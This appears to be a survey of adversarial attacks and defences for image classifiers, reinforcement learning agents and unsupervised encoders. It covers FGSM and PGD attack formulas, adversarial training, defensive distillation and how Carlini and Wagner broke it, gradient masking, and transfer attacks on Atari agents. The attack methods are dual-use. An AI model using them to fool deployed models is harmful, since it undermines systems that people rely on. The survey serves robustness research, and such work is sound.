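# Defending reinforcement learning agents and unsupervised representations against adversarial attacks: what carries over from image classifiers

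## Background: adversarial perturbations, trained agents and learning without labels

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a machine-learning model's input, chosen to make the model behave badly. Researchers have studied these changes most closely in image classifiers, which are networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes, and designed most of the known defences for classifiers trained on labelled images. Other kinds of model have the same weakness. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards how to act over many steps, can choose disastrous actions after a tiny change to its camera image or sensor readings. An encoder, which is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use, often learns without labels, and it can produce the wrong numbers. It is much less clear whether the defences carry over too. *Distillation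 as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) presented distillation, in which one network learns from the outputs of another, as a defence for classifiers. Other researchers broke that defence in 2016, but versions of it have since reappeared for both agents and encoders.

The Atari game Pong shows how small a harmful change can be. Scores in Pong run from −21, when a player loses every point, to +21. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a standard agent that scored +21 in each of 50 test games. They then altered the image the agent received before each move, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, or one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image. The agent then scored −21 in every game. The attack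 changed only the images the agent received, not the game itself.

### How attackers compute a perturbation

Here $x$ is the original input and $x'$ is the altered one. The perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, is the largest change the attacker may make. In most of this literature it applies to each number in the input separately, so no pixel or sensor reading may move by more than $\varepsilon$. This constraint is written $\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the max norm. Some papers instead limit the total (Euclidean) size of the change, so two budgets are comparable only if they use the same norm and the same input scale. The attacker aims for any wrong answer in an untargeted attack and for a particular wrong answer in a targeted one.

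To find the perturbation, attackers borrow the machinery of training. A classifier learns by adjusting its weights $\theta$ to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. The attacker holds the weights still and adjusts the input, in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the cheapest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

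$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives how quickly the loss changes as each input number increases. FGSM keeps only the signs and moves every number by the full budget, up where the sign is positive and down where it is negative.

For example, suppose a logistic regression with two features gives class 1 the probability $\sigma(3x_1 - 2x_2)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. At $x = (0.5, 0.6)$, the score $3x_1 - 2x_2$ is 0.3 and the probability is 0.57, so the model correctly predicts class 1. The gradient of the loss with respect to $x$ is $-(1-0.57)\cdot(3,-2) \approx (-1.28, 0.85)$, and its signs are $(-1, +1)$. Moving each feature by $\varepsilon = 0.1$ in the direction of its sign gives the attacked input $(0.4, 0.7)$. This lowers the score to −0.2 and the probability to 0.45, so the model predicts class 0. Of the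 four ways to move both features by exactly 0.1, only this one changes the prediction, which is why random noise of the same size does much less damage.

The attack is harder when the model has only two features. It can move a linear model's score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights (here $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$), so the damage grows with the number of inputs even though the budget for each input stays the same. An Atari agent may receive 28,224 numbers at once, and a shift of 1/255 in each can move a linear score by about 111 times the average absolute weight. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to explain their failures. For a truly linear model, FGSM finds the worst perturbation within the budget. In their test on handwritten 3s and 7s, with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, it raised a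 logistic regression's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

In a deep network the loss surface bends, and a single large step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

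where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ pulls the result back inside the budget. For the max norm, $\Pi$ simply clips each number to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget. Zhang and colleagues used ten PGD steps per frame on their Pong agent.

To test how close PGD comes to the worst case, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their experiments could not rule out isolated inputs with much higher loss that gradients would not lead to, so surviving PGD is evidence of robustness but not proof.

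### What the attacker knows

The formulas above assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute its gradients. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defends this strong assumption as a way to test a system against the worst adversary it might meet. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. That is often enough, because the attacker can use the outputs to estimate the gradient or to search along the boundary between classes. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. Gray-box attacks lie between the two. In one variety that matters particularly for encoders, the attacker knows how the system represents its inputs but does not know the classifier built on top. This is realistic because organisations increasingly build on pretrained models that they did not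 train.

A transfer attack needs even less contact with the target. The attacker trains a substitute model, runs a white-box attack on it, and sends the resulting inputs to the real system. This works because separately trained models tend to make mistakes on the same inputs. It also gets around gradient masking, where a defence hides useful gradients but the harmful inputs still exist. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) gives the example of a classifier that reports only its top class. Tiny changes to an image no longer change the output, so the gradient vanishes, but every image that fooled the classifier before still fools it.

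The most demanding test is an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how the defence works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) show that this test must also be done well. They attacked thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, although almost all had already passed some adaptive evaluation by their designers. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, where many designers had reused an attack built for an earlier defence. A good score against standard attacks is therefore weak evidence of robustness in any setting. Tramèr and colleagues also concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". That conclusion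 now looks weaker, since *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) benchmarks language models on breaking image defences on their own.

All of these attacks take place after training, and distillation and related defences are meant to stop them. An attacker with access to the training process can instead poison the data, or plant a backdoor that makes the model fail whenever a chosen pattern appears, but those threats are separate and have their own defences.

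### Adversarial training

The most durable defence for classifiers trains the model on attacks against itself. Mądry and colleagues express it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner part is the attack, which finds the perturbation $\delta$ in the allowed set $S$ that maximizes the loss for a given image $x$ with label $y$. The outer part is ordinary training, which looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images against the current weights, then updates the weights on the perturbed images with their original labels. A ten-step attack adds roughly ten gradient computations to every update, so training takes much more compute. Adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy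 on clean images.

On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training with FGSM reduced a network's error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained with random noise of the same maximum size, which left the error at 86% to 90%. Mądry and colleagues used the stronger PGD attack in both training and testing, and reached accuracy under attack of more than 89% on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. If the inner maximum were exact, a low loss would guarantee that no allowed perturbation succeeds. PGD only approximates that maximum, and the benefit can disappear when the attack used in training is too weak. For example, Tramèr and colleagues found that combining certain defences with adversarial training gave less robustness than adversarial training alone.

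### Agents that learn from reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent through the consequences of its actions. At each time step, the environment is in some state $s_t$. The agent receives an observation of that state, chooses an action $a_t$, and receives a reward $r_t$, after which the environment moves to a new state. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2013), the state is the game emulator's internal memory, the observation is the picture on the screen, and the reward is the change in score. Many papers use one letter for both state and observation. As Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, this is harmless when the observation reveals everything relevant. But a single frame of Pong doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so Mnih and colleagues gave their network the last four frames together.

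The agent's policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule that turns what it observes into an action or into probabilities over actions. Training aims for a high return, the total reward from the present onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

Here $T$ is the last step and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a point won ten steps from now is worth about 0.35 of a point won immediately.

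A Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, is the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. For the best possible policy these values obey the Bellman equation,

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state: an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards. A deep Q-network (DQN), the design that Mnih and colleagues introduced, estimates these values with a neural network. The input is four greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels. The output is one number per legal action (between 4 and 18 of them, depending on the game), and the agent normally plays the action with the highest number. To train the network, the algorithm compares $Q(s,a)$ with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, computed from the network's own earlier weights, and reduces the squared difference.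 It draws its examples at random from a store of past experience, because consecutive frames resemble each other too closely to make good training data.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's weights directly to increase expected return, rather than deriving the policy from estimated values. Many also train a second network, the critic, to estimate values and stabilise training. The policy network outputs a probability for each action when there are only a few to choose from. For continuous actions, such as the torques in a robot's joints, it typically outputs the mean of a normal distribution from which the agent samples its action.

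An observation attack changes what the agent sees without changing the state. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, an adversary replaces $s$ with $\nu(s)$, chosen from a set $B(s)$ of permitted neighbours. The agent acts on $\nu(s)$, while the environment transitions from the true $s$. Their example is a car that plans a safe route from a false GPS reading and drives into a wall. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes observation attacks from changes to the dynamics, such as different friction or mass, which alter an action's effect. An opponent in a two-player game differs from both because its moves change the state itself.

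### Encoders that learn without labels

Unsupervised learning trains a model on data without labels. The models of interest are mostly encoders, which are networks $f$ that map an input $x$ to a vector $z = f(x)$, called its embedding. The embedding often has a few hundred or a few thousand entries. A useful encoder maps inputs with similar content to nearby embeddings, so that a user can solve a new problem with few labelled examples.

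Contrastive learning is one common way to train such an encoder. The trainer makes two altered copies of an image, for instance by cropping it and shifting its colours, and rewards the encoder for giving the copies similar embeddings while keeping other images at a distance. A widely used loss for one copy is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z^+)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z_k)/\tau)}$$

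where $z^+$ is the embedding of the matching copy, the sum runs over that copy and the unrelated images, $\mathrm{sim}$ measures similarity, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how heavily the closest competitors count. The pairing of copies does the work that labels do elsewhere, and many authors accordingly speak of self-supervised learning.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns by reconstruction. Its encoder turns an input into a probability distribution $q(z \mid x)$ over short codes, usually a bell curve with its own centre and width in each dimension, and a decoder tries to rebuild the input from a code drawn at random from that distribution. Training maximises

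$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}[\log p(x \mid z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term favours faithful reconstruction. The second measures how far the distribution of the codes is from a standard distribution $p(z)$, and keeps the two close. Clustering divides the data into numbered groups, for example by assigning each point to the nearest of $k$ centres. A person then has to decide what each group means.

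Researchers usually evaluate an encoder on a downstream task. They freeze its weights, compute embeddings for a labelled dataset, and train a linear classifier on those embeddings. High accuracy shows that the embeddings already separate the classes. An attacker can target either the classifier's output or the embedding itself, which other systems may also use.

### What classifier defences take for granted

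Papernot and colleagues explicitly limited their defence to supervised classification. In that setting, each input has a correct label, the model outputs a vector of probabilities over classes, the dataset stays fixed during training, and harm can be measured one input at a time. These conditions hold so reliably that designers of defences seldom mention them. Agents and encoders each lack some of these conditions, but not the same ones.

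FGSM, PGD and adversarial training all use the label $y$ in the loss. An agent has no such label, only rewards, which according to Mnih and colleagues may arrive thousands of steps after the action that earned them. Attackers and defenders therefore tend to use the agent's own preferred action in place of the label. The formulas can then be computed, but their meaning changes, because the preferred action may be a mistake, or another action may be equally good, in which case switching to it does no harm. For an encoder, the natural substitute is the embedding of the clean input. Schott and colleagues give the general form of an attack without labels, which looks for the $x'$ within the budget that maximises the difference between $f(x)$ and $f(x')$. The attack has to start from a point slightly displaced from $x$, because at $x' = x$ the difference is at its minimum of zero, and for the usual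 measures of difference the gradient is zero there too. A targeted version also needs no label. It moves $x'$ until its internal features match those of another chosen input, a technique that Tramèr and colleagues found effective against classifiers designed to detect attacks.

Defensive distillation trains a second network on the class probabilities that a first network outputs. Policy-gradient agents with a short list of actions also output probabilities, so they meet this requirement. A DQN outputs expected returns instead. A softmax can convert these to probabilities by dividing each value by a temperature, exponentiating, and rescaling the results to sum to one. However, the resulting probabilities depend on the units of the reward. In Murphy's example, values of 4.9 and 5.1 at temperature 1 become probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55. Multiplying all rewards by ten changes these to 0.12 and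 0.88, even though the game is the same. An embedding has no classes. A VAE encoder does output a distribution, but over codes whose dimensions need not correspond to anything a person would name.

An unsupervised encoder, like an image classifier, learns from a fixed dataset, though its images may lack labels. A reinforcement learning agent generates its own data by acting, so every change to its policy changes the states it visits next. A defender who perturbs observations during training therefore also changes which situations the agent learns from. This complicates testing too. Researchers can compare a classifier's answers on the same images before and after an attack, but an attacked agent soon reaches states that the unattacked agent never visited.

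The total harm to a classifier is the sum of its errors on separate images, but the harm from an agent's error depends on when it occurs. In Pong, a wrong move while the ball is travelling away may have no effect, while the same move just before contact loses the point, so the share of changed actions can be a poor guide to lost return. An attacker targeting an encoder works on one input at a time, as with a classifier, but the size of the harm is undefined until someone chooses a downstream task, and the people who train an encoder often do not know which classifiers will come later. If a linear classifier computes the score $w \cdot z + b$ from the embedding $z$, a shift $\Delta$ in the embedding changes the score by $w \cdot \Delta$. A large shift at right angles to $w$ has no effect on that classifier, but it may ruin the predictions of another whose weights point in a different direction.

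## Defensive distillation on image classifiers: the method, its refutation and what replaced it

Distillation began as a way to make networks smaller. A large "teacher" network assigns each training image a probability for every class, and a smaller "student" network is trained to reproduce those probabilities instead of the original labels. The probabilities carry more information than labels. If the teacher gives a badly written 7 a probability of 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", those values also reflect that the two digits can look alike. Papernot and colleagues kept this procedure but gave both networks the same architecture, because they wanted resistance to attack rather than compression. They expected a student trained on probabilities instead of labels to fit its training images less tightly and therefore react less sharply to small changes in an image.

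### The 2015 algorithm

A classifier's last layer receives one score per class, called a logit, and converts the logits $z_i$ into probabilities with a softmax. Defensive distillation adds a temperature $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l/T}}$$

Ordinary classifiers use $T = 1$. Suppose a classifier with three classes, "7", "1" and "4", gives an image the logits 10, 6 and 1. At $T = 1$ the probabilities are 0.982, 0.018 and 0.0001. At $T = 20$ the same logits give 0.407, 0.333 and 0.260. The order of the classes stays the same, but the probabilities are much closer together.

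The algorithm has four steps:

1. Train the teacher on the ordinary labels, with $T$ well above 1.
2. Run the teacher on every training image, still at temperature $T$, and record its probabilities.
3. Train the student on the same images at the same $T$, with the recorded probabilities as targets.
4. Set the student's temperature to 1 and deploy it.

Papernot and colleagues tested the result with an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount, up to a limit of 112 input values. They took 100 test images from each of two datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and tried to push each image into each of the nine wrong classes. The attack's success rate fell steeply as the training temperature rose:

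| Training temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91.00% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67.00% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on clean images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. Students trained at $T = 1$ also learned from a teacher's probabilities, yet they were about as easy to attack as undistilled networks, so nearly all of the apparent protection came from raising the temperature.

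The gradients that the attack relied on had also shrunk, by factors of more than $10^{30}$. At $T = 100$, 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had an average gradient below $10^{-40}$, compared with 8 for the undistilled network. Papernot and colleagues read this as evidence of a smoother classifier. They showed that if the logits stay fixed, raising $T$ makes the probabilities less sensitive to the input. They suggested that the weights preserve this lower sensitivity after $T$ returns to 1, but acknowledged that this needed further analysis. They also argued that the defence would not start an arms race, since it was unclear how an attacker could make use of knowing about it.

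In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported a second test that seemed to support the defense. It attacked MNIST networks with FGSM, a one-step gradient attack that could change each pixel's brightness by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack succeeded 88.03% of the time on an ordinary network and less than 1.5% of the time on one distilled at temperature $T = 100$.

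### How the defence failed

The argument about sensitivity assumes fixed logits, but training changes them. At $T = 20$, logits of 10, 6 and 1 produce similar probabilities for all three classes, so the teacher's loss is high because the label assigns all the probability to "7". Training therefore enlarges the logits until they offset the division by 20. Logits of 200, 120 and 20 at $T = 20$ give the same confident probabilities as 10, 6 and 1 at $T = 1$. The student has to match the teacher at the same temperature, so it ends up with large logits too. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, confirmed this on MNIST, where the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average in an undistilled network and to 482 in one distilled at $T = 100$.

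At deployment the division disappears and the large logits remain. In the example, the gap between "7" and "1" is now 80, so the probability of "1" is about $e^{-80}$, or $1.8 \times 10^{-35}$. The derivative of a softmax output at $T = 1$ with respect to input number $x_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x_j} = \sum_{l \neq i} p_i\, p_l\, \frac{\partial (z_i - z_l)}{\partial x_j}$$

Every term multiplies the probabilities of two different classes, so all the terms are tiny when one probability is almost 1 and the rest are almost 0. Here they reduce the gradient by a factor of more than $10^{30}$, even though the logits have become 20 times steeper. At $T = 100$ the gap would be 400 and the probability of "1" about $10^{-174}$. The smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores a gradient of exactly zero and the attack has no direction to follow.

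Scaling up the logits does not move the boundary between the classes. If distillation multiplies every logit by 20, an attacker has to close a gap 20 times as wide, but each change to the image also moves the logits 20 times as far, so the same perturbation still changes the predicted class.

Carlini and Wagner's first attack slightly modified the one Papernot and colleagues had used. They divided the student's logits by $T$ before the softmax, which restored the gradients, and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. On MNIST networks distilled at $T = 100$, the new attack reached its chosen target class for 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. Against an undistilled network, it succeeded 86% of the time. The comparison is slightly unfair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but it gives no sign that distillation helped.

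They followed this with a more general attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). It looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x+\delta) - Z_t(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where $Z_i$ is the logit for class $i$ and $t$ is the class the attacker wants. The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second measures how far the target class trails its strongest rival, and it bypasses the softmax entirely. A search finds a suitable weight $c$. Raising $\kappa$ above zero makes the attack continue until the network picks the wrong class by a clear margin.

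An older version of the few-pixel attack used logits but also failed on distilled networks, because it treated changes to every logit as equally important. It would reject a pixel that raised the target class's logit by 10 if the same pixel raised the logit of a very unlikely class by 15. Carlini and Wagner avoided this by comparing the target's logit only with the highest logit among the other classes.

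Carlini and Wagner built versions of the attack for three measures of size: the number of changed pixels, the Euclidean size of the change, and the largest change to any one value. All three succeeded on 100% of the images they tried, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, against networks distilled at $T = 100$. With randomly chosen target classes, distillation raised the average largest change from 0.16 to 0.18 of the brightness range on MNIST, and from 0.013 to 0.023 on CIFAR-10. They considered the benefit marginal. The CIFAR-10 figure nearly doubled, but only to about six brightness levels out of 255. They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the Euclidean size of the perturbation needed.

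Dividing the logits by $T$ makes several older attacks work again on distilled networks, but not FGSM. Carlini and Wagner could not explain why, and the result remains unexplained. The low FGSM success rate that Papernot and McDaniel reported was therefore real, but it showed only that one weak attack failed.

### Gradient masking

Defensive distillation became the standard example of gradient masking, in which a defence hides the gradients that attackers use but does not remove the adversarial examples. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which Papernot co-wrote, introduced the term and showed the effect in distilled MNIST networks. FGSM failed when the attacker computed it directly on the distilled network, but succeeded at all three temperatures tested (5, 10 and 100) when the attacker computed it on an undistilled substitute and transferred the resulting examples.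 Carlini and Wagner's attack also transferred from an ordinary network to a distilled one, but near-certain success required a margin $\kappa$ of 40, compared with about 20 between two ordinary networks.

A transfer attack that beats a direct one is a warning sign of gradient masking, because the direct attacker knows more about the model. *Practical Black-Box Attacks* found the same pattern in a network adversarially trained with a small FGSM budget of 0.15. At an attack budget of 0.3, perturbations computed on the network itself succeeded 10.12% of the time, while those computed on a substitute succeeded 38.54% of the time. Training with a budget of 0.3 reduced the substitute's success rate to 1.31%. OpenAI described the masking in both defences as accidental. Models trained to resist attack seem to develop it easily unless something in the training prevents it.

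Other defences are designed to mask gradients, an effect that *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* calls obfuscated gradients. Some include a step that has no derivative or returns an incorrect one. Others randomise the input or the network, so the gradient changes from one run to the next. A third group runs such a long chain of computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

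Gradient masking remained a problem long after defensive distillation. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) lists it among the most common reasons that a defence looks effective and later breaks, and gives a saturated softmax as an example. The paper also shows that checking for it can take little effort. A plot of the loss around an image revealed a jagged surface with many local minima, on which simple gradient descent was unlikely to find an adversarial example. Holding the defence's random choices constant made the surface much smoother.

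### Scope, and a second attempt in 2017

Even before the refutation, Papernot and colleagues had limited their method to models with an "energy-based probability distribution", such as a softmax, which can include a temperature. They hoped to extend the method beyond classification, but warned that this would require "finding a substitute for probability vectors" with similar properties. Researchers who distil agents or unsupervised encoders have to choose such a substitute. If the new output can saturate, attacks through it may fail for the same superficial reason that they failed on distilled classifiers.

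Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accepted that attackers could evade the original defence and that it masked gradients. Their revision keeps the temperature at 1 throughout and transfers the teacher's uncertainty instead of its class probabilities. To measure that uncertainty, they run the teacher 20 times on each training image, randomly switching off some of its neurons each time, and compute the variance $\sigma(x)$ of the logits. The student has one extra output, an "outlier" class for suspicious inputs. Its target for that class is

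$$\alpha \cdot \frac{\sigma(x)}{\max_{x'} \sigma(x')}$$

and the correct class gets the remainder. With their setting of $\alpha = 0.9$, an image with half the maximum variance gets a target of 0.45 for "outlier" and 0.55 for its correct class. A further term in the loss deals with very small perturbations. Little of the original idea survives in this version, because the new targets contain no information about which digits resemble each other.

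On MNIST, the revised student classified 97.28% of clean images correctly, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network. It recovered the right class or flagged the input as an outlier for a large share of FGSM-style and few-pixel attacks with a Euclidean size below 4. Attacks from substitute models did about as well as direct ones, which is some evidence against gradient masking. However, a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack still succeeded when the attacker set the margin $\kappa$ between 2 and 2.5. Papernot and McDaniel called their evaluation preliminary. They tested only one easy dataset and used existing attacks rather than one designed to avoid the outlier class, so the result doesn't show how well the revision would work against an adaptive attacker.

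### Learning from a robust teacher

Later work gave distillation a different job. Adversarial distillation starts with a teacher that already resists attack, usually through adversarial training, and tries to pass that robustness to a smaller student. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, train the student by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(S(x+\delta),\, R(x)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell\big(S(x),\, y\big)\Big]$$

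where $S$ and $R$ are the probabilities from the student and the robust teacher at temperature $T$, KL measures the difference between them, and $\ell$ is the usual classification loss on the label $y$. For each batch, ten PGD steps find the perturbation $\delta$ that most damages the student's classification. The student must then give the perturbed image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the smaller gradients that come from dividing the logits by $T$. In most of their experiments $\alpha$ is 1, so the second term disappears.

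Ordinary distillation from an undefended teacher, at a temperature of 30, produced a CIFAR-10 student that classified 94.92% of clean images correctly. Its robust accuracy, meaning its accuracy on attacked images, was 0.0% under 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255. A robust teacher, with 44.46% robust accuracy, produced a small student with 38.21%, although the student was trained only on clean images. Adding perturbed images to the training, as in the formula above, raised the student's robust accuracy to 50.22%, higher than its teacher's.

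Most of that robustness comes from the perturbed images. The same small network reached 46.90% with adversarial training and no teacher, and 44.61% with perturbed images and an undefended teacher. A good teacher therefore added roughly three to six points in these experiments. Lengthening the attack from 20 PGD steps to 1,000 reduced the robust accuracy of a student trained with another robust teacher only from 50.42% to 49.98%. The method took about 41 hours, as did adversarial training, compared with five for distillation on clean images.

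Goldblum and colleagues also found that robustness did not always transfer. When they distilled on clean images, a larger teacher with 56.61% robust accuracy produced a student with only 21.69%, though the first teacher had just 44.46%. Distilling on perturbed images raised the student's robust accuracy to 50.42%, but using perturbed images was no longer enough with the much stronger teachers available a few years later.

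### Why stronger teachers can produce weaker students

Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, used a later variant of adversarial distillation to train the same small CIFAR-10 student with a range of published robust teachers. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. The student reached 44.07% robust accuracy with a teacher at 73.71%, but 52.21% with a teacher at 56.94%. A strong form of adversarial training without a teacher gave 46.46%, so using the most robust teacher lowered the student's robust accuracy.

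Lee and Chung's results don't fit well with the usual explanation, that a small student cannot follow a much larger teacher. A 28-layer teacher with 63.38% robust accuracy produced a student with 41.08%, but a 70-layer teacher with almost the same robust accuracy, 64.20%, produced one with 50.94%. The poor teachers all gave the right answer with near-certainty, even on images that the student's attacker had perturbed. Their students showed severe robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks during training and then declines, while accuracy on attacked training images keeps improving. When Lee and Chung made a good teacher's outputs more confident by gradually mixing in the true labels, the student became less stable and overfitted more. This is better evidence than the comparison between teachers, because those teachers differ in many other ways.

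*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) traces the harm to particular training images. Lee and Chung trained 60 copies of each student architecture, using six training methods and ten random seeds, and looked for images that every copy misclassified at the point in training when it was most robust. They found 5,217 such images among the 50,000 in the training set for ResNet-18, the small student in their main experiments, and 1,559 for WRN-34-10, a much larger network. They call these images robustly unlearnable, but the label always refers to a particular architecture. A large teacher can often robustly classify the images that a small student cannot learn, using features that the student cannot represent.

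The explanation follows from the gradient of the loss. With two classes, the gradient with respect to the student's output score is the student's probability minus the teacher's. Suppose the student has learned no feature that helps classify an image, so it outputs a probability of 0.5. If the teacher also outputs 0.5, the gradient is zero and training on that image does not change the student. If the teacher outputs 0.99, the gradient is −0.49, and its magnitude stays large until the student becomes confident too. Since the student cannot use the feature the teacher relies on, it can only become confident by memorising accidental details of that image. An attacker can then exploit the student's sensitivity to those details on other images.

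Lee and Chung proved that this happens in a simplified two-layer network. The student's error rate under attack stays at around one half or more when the teacher is confident on the unlearnable images, and approaches zero when the teacher is uncertain. The proof assumes that the student cannot detect the missing feature at all, which is stricter than anything known about real networks. But experiments on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern. As Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of the learnable training images with unlearnable ones, students of a confident teacher got worse, while students of an uncertain teacher remained stable.

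They then compared two teachers across five methods of adversarial distillation and found that the choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of method. The entropy of the teachers' probabilities on the unlearnable images, which measures their uncertainty, averaged 0.059 for one and 1.882 for the other. Students of the confident teacher averaged 40.68% robust accuracy, and students of the uncertain one averaged 50.59%. Robust accuracy fell from its peak by an average of 7.23 points with the confident teacher and 0.53 points with the uncertain one.

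There are two practical remedies. The 2025 paper gives each training image a weight that rises with the teacher's uncertainty about the perturbed version. With the 73.71% teacher, the student reached 50.34%, compared with 44.94% under the best earlier method. That is slightly below what the same student achieved with a better-suited teacher and no reweighting. The 2026 paper instead recommends choosing the teacher by its entropy on images that an adversarially trained reference model gets wrong. Across a wide collection of published models, this entropy predicted the student's robustness well, while teachers with higher robust accuracy tended to produce less robust students. Identifying those images requires labels, so anyone distilling an agent or an unsupervised encoder would need another way to tell where a teacher's confidence is likely to do harm.

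## Attack experiments on trained agents

The first attacks on trained agents treated the agent as a classifier whose classes were its actions. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) applied FGSM to every image that agents received while playing four Atari games, using each agent's preferred action as the label. The attack pushed the agent away from that action one frame at a time, without accounting for what would happen next.

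Huang and colleagues attacked agents trained with DQN and with two policy-gradient methods, TRPO and A3C. Attacking the DQN required an extra step. It always plays its top action, so the gradient of the loss is zero almost everywhere, and an ordinary DQN therefore masks its gradients even without a defence. To compute perturbations, they converted the Q-values to probabilities with a softmax at temperature 1, but the agent still played its top action.

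In many cases, changing each input by at most 0.001, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, cut the agent's score by half or more. One brightness level in an 8-bit image is about 0.004, so saving the altered image in that format would erase the perturbation. An attacker would have to change the numbers inside the agent's software after the software had read the screen. Another version of the attack kept the same limit on the total change but concentrated the change on the few most influential pixels. With 28,224 inputs, that total is enough to move about 28 values across the whole brightness range. This version did the most damage, and in one Pong frame it drew a fake ball below the real one.

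The direction of a perturbation to an agent's input matters much more than its presence. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) found adversarial perturbations about ten times as effective against agents as random noise.

### Attacks without the agent's weights

Huang and colleagues also computed perturbations on one agent and used them on another. The attacks weakened as the attacker knew less about the target. They did the most damage when computed with the target's own weights, less with an agent trained by the same algorithm from a different random start, and the least with an agent trained by a different algorithm. Even attacks transferred between algorithms lowered scores considerably in most games. Transfer could have failed, because each agent gathers its own training data and two agents could learn to play the same game from quite different features.

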